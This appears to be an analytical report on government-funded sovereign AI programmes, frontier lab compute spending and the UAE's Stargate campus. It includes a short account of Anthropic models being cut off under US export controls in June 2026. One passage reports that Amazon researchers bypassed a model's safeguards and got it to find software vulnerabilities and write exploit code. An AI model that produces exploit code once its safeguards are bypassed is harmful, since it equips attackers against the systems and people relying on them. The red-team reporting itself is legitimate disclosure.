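# Sovereign AI infrastructure programmes and whether foreign state funding can challenge American frontier labs

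## What sovereign AI programmes are and why governments fund them

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed project that spends substantial public money on building national computing capacity, AI models or datasets for strategic reasons. Governments on every inhabited continent now run at least one. They are reacting to the concentration of power in a few American companies, called frontier labs, that train the most capable AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Most other countries rent access to these models. Chinese developers come closest to matching the American labs.

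The phrase "sovereign AI" came out of European debates on data protection around 2020. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, popularised it from November 2023. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, points out that Huang has a commercial interest in the idea, since a country that follows his advice will mostly fill its new data centres with Nvidia chips.

### What a government has to build

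A frontier model is one with general capability at or near the highest available at a given date. It consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is the later stage, when the finished model answers users.

The South Korean model A.X K1 illustrates the work involved, even though it is well short of the frontier. The telecoms company SK Telecom trained it from scratch with government support, using about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in this case. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, SK Telecom used 1,024 Nvidia H200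 chips, later 1,536, for about 73 days. A single H200 would have needed more than two hundred years to do the same training.

Chips that share a training run exchange results constantly, so they have to sit close together on fast connections, and they need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Training therefore takes a large data centre, and developers describe a data centre's size by its power, in megawatts or, for the biggest, gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). Inference also needs chips, for as long as anyone uses the model. Shamir (2026) notes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that Anthropic tightened peak-hour limits for paying customers in March 2026 because it was short of capacity.

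These layers depend on one another, since good data and researchers are of little use without chips, and the chips need a building and a power connection. Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that contain American technology. Dale argues that, on a strict reading, only China comes near self-sufficiency, and it works with less advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States depends on foreign factories but has enough influence over them to get what it wants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore prefers the term "partial sovereignty", in which a state controls some layers and buys the rest. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent.

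### How many programmes there are

The Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public count of sovereign AI projects. It counts a project only if a government backs it, it is explicitly tied to national strategic interests, and it involves material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. This excludes strategy papers with no budget and data centres that American cloud companies build abroad purely as their own ventures.

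The August 2026 update, with data to the end of June, lists 185 projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published two days later, lists 184 in 67 countries and the European Union. There was one project in January 2023. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Forty percent of the countries back only one project.

The money is far more concentrated than the projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 percent. CNAS's totals combine announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, and its sources do not reliably separate them. The ranking is therefore of disclosed sums, and it could look quite different if it counted only working data centres.

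Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 public or public-private AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018 and second only to China's 85. Most of the disclosed money, however, is outside Europe.

American companies are disclosed partners in about half of the more than 170 national infrastructure and model projects in the index. Over three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. These figures probably understate dependence on American companies. The entry for A.X K1, for example, names only Korean partners, but the model was trained on Nvidia chips.

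### Why governments pay

National security is a pressing reason to fund sovereign AI for most of the countries that Chatham House, the London policy institute, reviewed. Britain's 2025 defence review treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of weapons and defences. The concern is also legal, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. A Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that this sort of claim puts the country's control of its data at risk.

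The economic case varies by country. Japan has a shrinking workforce and wants AI to raise productivity. Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and use by 2030. Some governments also fund models because American ones serve speakers of local languages badly. Examples include Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Alia, which covers Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque. Authoritarian governments have another reason, because a domestic model is easier to censor.

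Governments also fear that a foreign supplier, or its government, will cut off access. For AI models, this fear was hypothetical until June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.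 Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export, although three of its advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, supported the opposite view. Commerce justified the order by the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person, including those from allied countries. An Anthropic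 customer with employees in Canada sued.

On June 26 the US Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique and promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

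Foreign governments reacted within days. A European Commission spokesperson said that measures such as the US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when they lost access to Mythos 5 (Hong, 2026, *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the cut-off, but said Canada and others would be at fault if they did not now "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*). In India, the debate produced proposals for a public fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed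 India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

G7 leaders met in France that same week and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allies access to the best American models. President Emmanuel Macron argued there that nobody would buy American AI that might become unavailable at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also called the order "strictly nationalist" and said that France would put more money into its own AI industry (Newsday, 2026). The allies wanted better access to American models while also reducing their dependence on them.

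The cut-off probably did little damage. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, observed at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and still on sale, and that few jobs in the European economy needed Anthropic's best model, with cyberdefence the main exception. But the political effect outlasted the 18 days. On August 31 Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean AI official, warned that controls on frontier models could return at any time, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Ha also wanted a review of whether South Korea's national model project could still narrow the gap with the frontier.

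The order applied to the model wherever its servers were, and it covered transfers within a foreign country. A state-funded data centre in Europe or the Gulf that served Fable 5 would have lost it the same evening. An open-weight model would have kept running, because the user has already downloaded its parameters.

### How a state can pay

The simplest form of state funding is a grant, which the recipient keeps. South Korea's science ministry supported A.X K1 with grants of undisclosed size, while SK Telecom procured the chips itself. The state can also take equity in a company, gaining or losing along with the other owners. A loan must be repaid with interest, so it suits a data centre with paying tenants better than a research model without revenue.

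Governments can also buy computing time in advance. The benefit can exceed the sum spent, because a developer can borrow against a long contract with a reliable buyer (an anchor customer). With subsidised access, the state instead pays part of the computing bills of researchers and young companies, which is the purpose of Canada's AI Compute Access Fund.

Oil states can also fund AI through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned funds that invest national savings. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, owns the AI company Humain. This money does not necessarily go to domestic projects. According to Dale, MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund for AI, planned as of 2025 to invest $8 billion to $10 billion a year, mainly in the United States.

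Some of the largest announced sums do not yet have a funding mechanism. The European Commission's technology package of June 3, 2026 targets €422 billion in total investment over a decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the Commission had not yet decided how to finance it.

### Four meanings of "challenge"

Whether any of this money can challenge the American labs depends on what "challenge" means. The word has at least four possible meanings here, and a programme can succeed in one sense but not the others.

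1. Matching the best models. This means a model as capable as the best American one available on the same date. Only the United States and China are trying to lead at the frontier, in Chatham House's reading. CNAS finds that all the sovereign models trained from scratch lag far behind. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The target also moves: Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the growth in the cost of the leading edge at two to three and a half times a year, so a budget fixed for five years buys less of the frontier every year.

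2. Following months behind. A developer that stays a few months back can cover most of what users want, provided the gap does not widen. Shamir judged open-weight models to be at about that distance in June 2026.

3. Winning customers. Buyers often take the cheapest model that does the job, so a developer can sell without being the best. A data centre can win customers too, but if its main tenant is an American lab, the state has helped finance the company it meant to challenge.

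4. Reducing dependence. Here the test is what keeps working after a foreign government says no. Woodward and Rogoyski think that control over inference, deployment and data is within reach of most states, while training at the leaders' pace is not. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Apertus, a public Swiss model, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but on this task the adapted version beats Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta.

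The fourth aim is the most modest, but even there, a country that makes progress on one layer can still depend on foreign suppliers for another. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama family. Their owners can keep running the versions they have downloaded, whatever the US government decides, but they have no right to the next one. Similarly, a national data centre frees a government from relying on American cloud companies, but it still needs American chips.

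## What American frontier labs spend on computing power

Google, which Alphabet owns, builds its own data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs, chiefly from cloud companies. A state programme can therefore be compared with what cloud companies invest in buildings and chips, or with the smaller sums the labs pay to use them.

### Capital spending in 2026

As of late October, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. They have already spent most of that money. The table compares their latest plans with their July plans and shows their free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid for its running costs and investments.

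| Company | Plan for 2026, July | Plan for 2026, October | Free cash flow, July to September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220bn | $220bn | −$7.6bn |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $175bn | $170bn | +$18.6bn |
| Meta | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |

The Amazon figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, Alphabet's plan from TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* and Microsoft's from Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, but its $170 billion only makes sense for calendar 2026. It spent $45.2 billion from July to September, a rate of about $181 billion a year, and expects to spend faster (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*).

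Not all of this money goes to frontier AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and the cloud companies rent capacity to all sorts of customers. Still, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that most of its spending is for AI. That spending is growing steeply, with $128 billion invested in 2025. The European Commission's ten-year target of €422 billion is less than these four companies plan to spend this year.

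They have also made large commitments for later years. Alphabet lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mainly on data centres, AI infrastructure and cloud capacity, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026).

Companies publish money far more readily than megawatts or chip counts, but Jassy gave investors one physical figure in October: Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. At that pace, Amazon needs six hours to install as many chips as SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. (Amazon designs some of its chips itself, so the two counts are not of identical hardware.)

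The research group Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that five American data centres would each reach about a gigawatt of capacity during 2026. The five included Colossus 2, which xAI is building in Memphis, and a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. These forecasts of capacity don't measure how many chips are working.

### The labs' own contracts

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which is now the best evidence of what a frontier lab pays for computing power. The latest version shows $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

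Anthropic must pay some of this total before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Journalists have also published smaller totals, from $518 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic left its own total blank in the first public version of the filing, so they added up the contracts themselves, combining guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates in different ways.

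The largest named contracts are below. Most of the details come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The Google figure is the higher one from the amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). All the sums are commitments or ceilings, and Anthropic has paid only a small part so far.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
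| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs | about $161.2bn | five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google | Google's TPUs | at least $121.3bn | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | at least $110.0bn | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
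| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9bn | 2033 | Only for a breach or late delivery |

Anthropic signed most of its computing commitments recently. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

Several of these suppliers are also rivals. SpaceX owns xAI, and Google trains Gemini. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and governments have a similar worry about American companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to depend less on its competitors. Partners find the sites and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them.

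OpenAI's contracts are harder to assess because its filing for a share sale is confidential and it will not list this year. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that was a round number for announced deals and is now a year old.

### What a gigawatt costs

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At the lower total, that leaves $15 billion for the building, cooling, power equipment and everything else. The cost is probably higher now, because memory chips are scarce and expensive.

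Electricity costs far less than construction. A one-gigawatt data centre running continuously at full power uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the yearly bill is about $530 million, or 1 percent of the construction cost. Getting enough electricity in one place is harder than paying for it.

The chips cost much more per year than the power because they lose value quickly. They may keep working for a long time, but newer chips do more with the same electricity, so a lab that trains on old ones has higher costs than labs with new ones. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom run for five years. If $35 billion of chips loses all its value over five years, the owner loses $7 billion a year, about thirteen times the electricity bill.

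Microsoft put three-quarters of its capital spending from July to September into short-lived assets, mostly processors, up from 66 percent in the previous three quarters, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. A government that makes one large payment for an AI data centre and expects to use it for decades, as it would a motorway, will own an outdated one within a few years.

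### The final training run and the rest of the bill

Estimates of a model's cost often cover only the final training run, the long computation that produces the released model. That run can be cheap. A.X K1's took at most 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost at most about $8 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

A lab's full bill is many times larger because the lab also pays for failed experiments, smaller test models, staff and the computing that serves its users. According to its prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most $640 million, which would leave at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

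Anthropic does not disclose how much of its computing spending went to final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that final runs used only a minority of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If that is still roughly right, a state that budgets for one training run has covered less than half of the computing that the research needs, and none of the researchers' pay.

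The growth rates usually given for training are also old. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for cost, which is growth of two to three and a half times a year, is based on a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the computing power used to train two OpenAI models. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵, 10,000 times as much. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase, to 2 × 10²⁹, was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts and after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That would be growth of 3.7 times a year from 2023.

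A.X K1 took about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Anthropic's accounts show that its computing bill for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the same period of 2026. Its total computing bill grew 3.8-fold. Both growth rates are above the 2024 range, but the comparison is rough because they cover all the research of one fast-growing company, while the older estimates were for single models. The figures show no sign of a slowdown that would help latecomers.

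### How the labs pay

The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion of annualised revenue by July 2026. Annualised revenue scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year, so it exceeds actual sales when a company is growing. Anthropic alone reached $81 billion on this measure by October 31, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

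Revenue matters so much because labs can reinvest it to earn more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for each dollar of computing it used to serve paying customers. After sales partners' fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or about $10.8 billion over the six months. That is more than its entire computing bill for training and research. The company spends this money on a better model, which attracts more customers, whose payments help finance the next round. Anthropic also says that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so adding capacity can increase sales quite directly.

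After a government spends $10 billion on grants, it has to find the next $10 billion in its budget. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone.

Even so, Anthropic needs investors as well as revenue to pay for the computing power it has ordered. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still lost $693 million on operations over the half-year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). In November it raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares.

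Suppliers are also a source of financing. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computing power to it, buy its services and compete with it. Supplier financing gets data centres built before Anthropic can pay for them, and few state-backed developers have partners with that much money.

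The big companies have started to rely on investors as well. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares between July and September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Meta has announced a share sale of about $35 billion, to be followed by another of up to $60 billion. Portfolio reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supply Meta, are interested in buying some of the shares. Their investment would help Meta pay for what it buys from them.

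Anthropic's obligations are risky because, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, they are largely fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, which is more than even the October revenue rate.

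Khaleej Times reports an additional $5 billion of computing costs for Anthropic in the third quarter and a fall in revenue per dollar spent on computing. These figures are consistent only if the $5 billion came on top of the second quarter's $5.6 billion. Anthropic would then have spent about $10.6 billion on computing in three months and received $1.60 in revenue for each dollar, down from $2.08. Companies often add capacity before they have the customers to use it, so one such quarter is little evidence of a lasting problem, but a few more would worry lenders.

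### The fall in AI shares

Investors were already nervous in the autumn of 2026 about high valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure, and Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia added to their worries. Meta's shares fell about 7 percent after its October results, and Alphabet's and Amazon's also dropped sharply after theirs. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent on November 5, The Next Web reported. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

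The falls have had little visible effect on spending plans. Amazon and Alphabet kept theirs in October, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Only Microsoft cut its plans, by $5 billion, which Mint attributes to outside suppliers delivering computing capacity late. Jassy said Amazon would invest "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet also expects a significant increase.

All of these statements came before November 5, however, and the companies will not give their next full set of plans until early 2027. The best later evidence is Anthropic's share sale, which shows that investors were evidently still willing to pay for frontier AI. On November 18, in the middle of the slump, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they opened 34 percent higher the next day.

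A longer slump would matter more than it would have a year earlier, because Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they take in and depend on lenders and shareholders to keep spending at this rate. The analyst Kunjan Sobhani pointed out in NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* that data centre companies have indicated they could slow down if they had to. But a cut of a third would still leave the four companies investing nearly $500 billion a year.

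### What a state could buy with $10 billion

At $50 billion per gigawatt, a $10 billion government grant would buy a national AI company a 200-megawatt data centre, assuming the company could buy chips and connect them to the grid without delay. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would hold 100,000 chips, which is as many as Amazon installs in 16 days.

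This is a lot for a single training run, 65 times as many chips as SK Telecom had for A.X K1. Even if the chips were no faster than SK Telecom's, they could perform more than 10²⁶ FLOP in the 73 days that SK Telecom's run lasted, over five times as many as GPT-4's training took. In September 2024, Belfield still used 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for runs larger than any yet carried out. The grant would therefore pay for a model that would have been at the frontier two years ago, at least in computing power.

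The national company's capacity is much less impressive as a share of a leading lab's. Anthropic does not publish its capacity in megawatts, so this comparison uses spending. The grant is worth $2 billion a year if spread over five years. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill comes to about $42 billion a year, so the national company would have around 5 percent of the computing that Anthropic already uses. It would have 2 percent of the computing covered by Anthropic's five largest contracts, which will cost $103 billion a year. Both percentages are rough, and probably a little low, because Anthropic's rent includes electricity and its suppliers' profits.

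The company could also rent computing power. SpaceX will charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the chips in their contract, which it expects to do in December 2026. At that rate, $10 billion would pay for a little over three months.

If the company builds instead, it has to pay another $105 million a year for electricity, as well as its researchers' salaries. It must also divide the 100,000 chips among training, experiments and users. After about five years it will need new chips, which would cost $7 billion at the same prices.

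## The United Arab Emirates: a state-backed campus built with American companies

The UAE-US AI Campus, near Abu Dhabi, is the largest AI data-centre project announced outside the United States and China. Donald Trump and the Emirati president unveiled it in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is to have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and an announced cost of about $30 billion. Builders have nearly finished the first 200 megawatts of that phase. The other 4 gigawatts of the campus are still only planned.

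### The companies behind it

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. It is formally private, but Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds the data centres, and another subsidiary, Core42, sells cloud services.

Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX, which invests in AI. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, back MGX. In July 2026 MGX finished raising $49 billion for a fund that had already invested in 14 companies, including Khazna.

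OpenAI, the main foreign partner, will operate Stargate UAE with Oracle, an American cloud company. Nvidia supplies the chips. The other partners are Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are also the partners in the original Stargate, a programme of data centres in the United States.

The $30 billion estimate looks low. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Omar Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister, gave it as a minimum in January 2026, when it was already 50% above the first forecast. Jensen Huang's estimate for a gigawatt includes $35 billion for Nvidia alone, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the whole phase at $37.9 billion. All of these figures are estimates of the final cost, not records of money spent.

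### The bargain with Washington

The UAE first tried to work with both American and Chinese technology companies. Joshi (2026) writes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that this ended in 2023, when the Biden administration restricted exports to the country because of its ties to China.

The May 2025 deal gave the UAE access to Nvidia's best chips. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, has since said that his country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. Joshi finds that the UAE has kept several important partnerships with China.

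Washington approved the chips on condition that the UAE make "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. If that means dollar for dollar, the UAE will pay for as much computing capacity in the United States as it builds at home. The much broader Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade also covers energy and manufacturing.

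MGX does much of the investing. It was an early backer of the American Stargate and joined a group that agreed in October 2025 to buy the American operator Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, as The National (2026) reported. It has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Since SpaceX owns xAI, MGX has a stake in three of the four main American frontier labs and profits if they stay ahead.

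The arrangement also depends on one administration's goodwill. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department promised to treat MGX's applications to import chips and servers favourably. MGX had earlier paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on the commerce secretary to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A later administration could reverse the policy after the UAE has made many of its American investments.

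### Who controls the capacity

According to Epoch AI, G42 will probably own the chips in Stargate UAE, and OpenAI will use them. The campus's computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments also agreed to tighten checks on the final customers. G42 wants to rent out the remaining 4 gigawatts in the same way. In 2025 it was discussing that capacity with other American hyperscalers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

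Neither government has said publicly how much of the campus is for Emirati users. Press reports in May 2025 described a draft agreement that allowed 500,000 advanced chips a year into the country, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Epoch AI also uses a figure of 100,000 chips a year for G42, but thinks G42 may have to share them with Oracle. Emirati developers would get at most a fifth of the chips, and could get less because G42 can rent its chips to foreigners.

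The most concrete promise to Emirati users is access to OpenAI's products. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished first phase could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. On November 2, 2026, Abu Dhabi's government signed an agreement with OpenAI on software that helps officials check permit applications against the rules, and a pilot already covers food imports. The models run on chips inside the UAE through OpenAI's local service, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, also signed a five-year deal to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

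This keeps the processing of government data in the country. It doesn't protect the government from an American order like the one that took Fable 5 away in June, because the model still belongs to OpenAI. The hardware also depends on Washington. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42's current right to buy chips without individual licences lapses in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or successfully reapplies.

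### The first 200 megawatts

OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025) that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. That December, the head of Mubadala narrowed the date to the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Khazna now says it will be the fourth quarter. A three-month delay is small for a large data centre, especially one built during a war. An unnamed executive told El Colombiano that work never stopped.

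As of November 18, 2026, Epoch AI still counted no capacity in operation. It projects that the first two buildings will be running in December, but its evidence is thin. Its latest satellite image of the site is a year old, and it inferred the December date by comparing the buildings with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman that is more than a year late. The first advanced chips had reached the country by May, according to Al Otaiba in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), but they may not have gone to this site.

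| Part of the campus | Capacity | Cost | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | $7.6bn (Epoch AI's estimate) | Nearly finished, due by the end of the year |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | $30.3bn (Epoch AI's estimate) | Announced, projected for January 2028 |
| Rest of the campus | 4,000 MW | No total published | Planned, layout under review |

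The first two buildings will probably hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips, the number given in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Epoch AI equates their computing power to that of 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. At the efficiency SK Telecom achieved, the two buildings could repeat its entire A.X K1 training run in about 11 hours.

The site is late by American standards, though. Epoch AI projected that five American data centres would each reach a gigawatt during 2026, but its median estimate for Stargate UAE is January 2028. That estimate allows for builders starting the remaining eight buildings at different times. In its optimistic case, with all eight under construction at once, the site reaches a gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027.

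The project may continue without the Stargate name. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites, and the campus has reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). OpenAI says only that it is making good progress in the UAE.

### What the war changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused fires and power cuts. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September Amazon still could not restore its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. In Bahrain, Amazon had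 given up on recovering data that customers had not moved out in time.

That loss is awkward for governments that want to keep their data at home, because the customers in Bahrain whose data survived were those who had moved it elsewhere. A government that forbids copies abroad needs several well-separated sites at home, and a country as small as Bahrain may not have room for them.

Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in April in a video with a map that purported to show the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. The threats resumed in October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and companies in the region against giving money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran.

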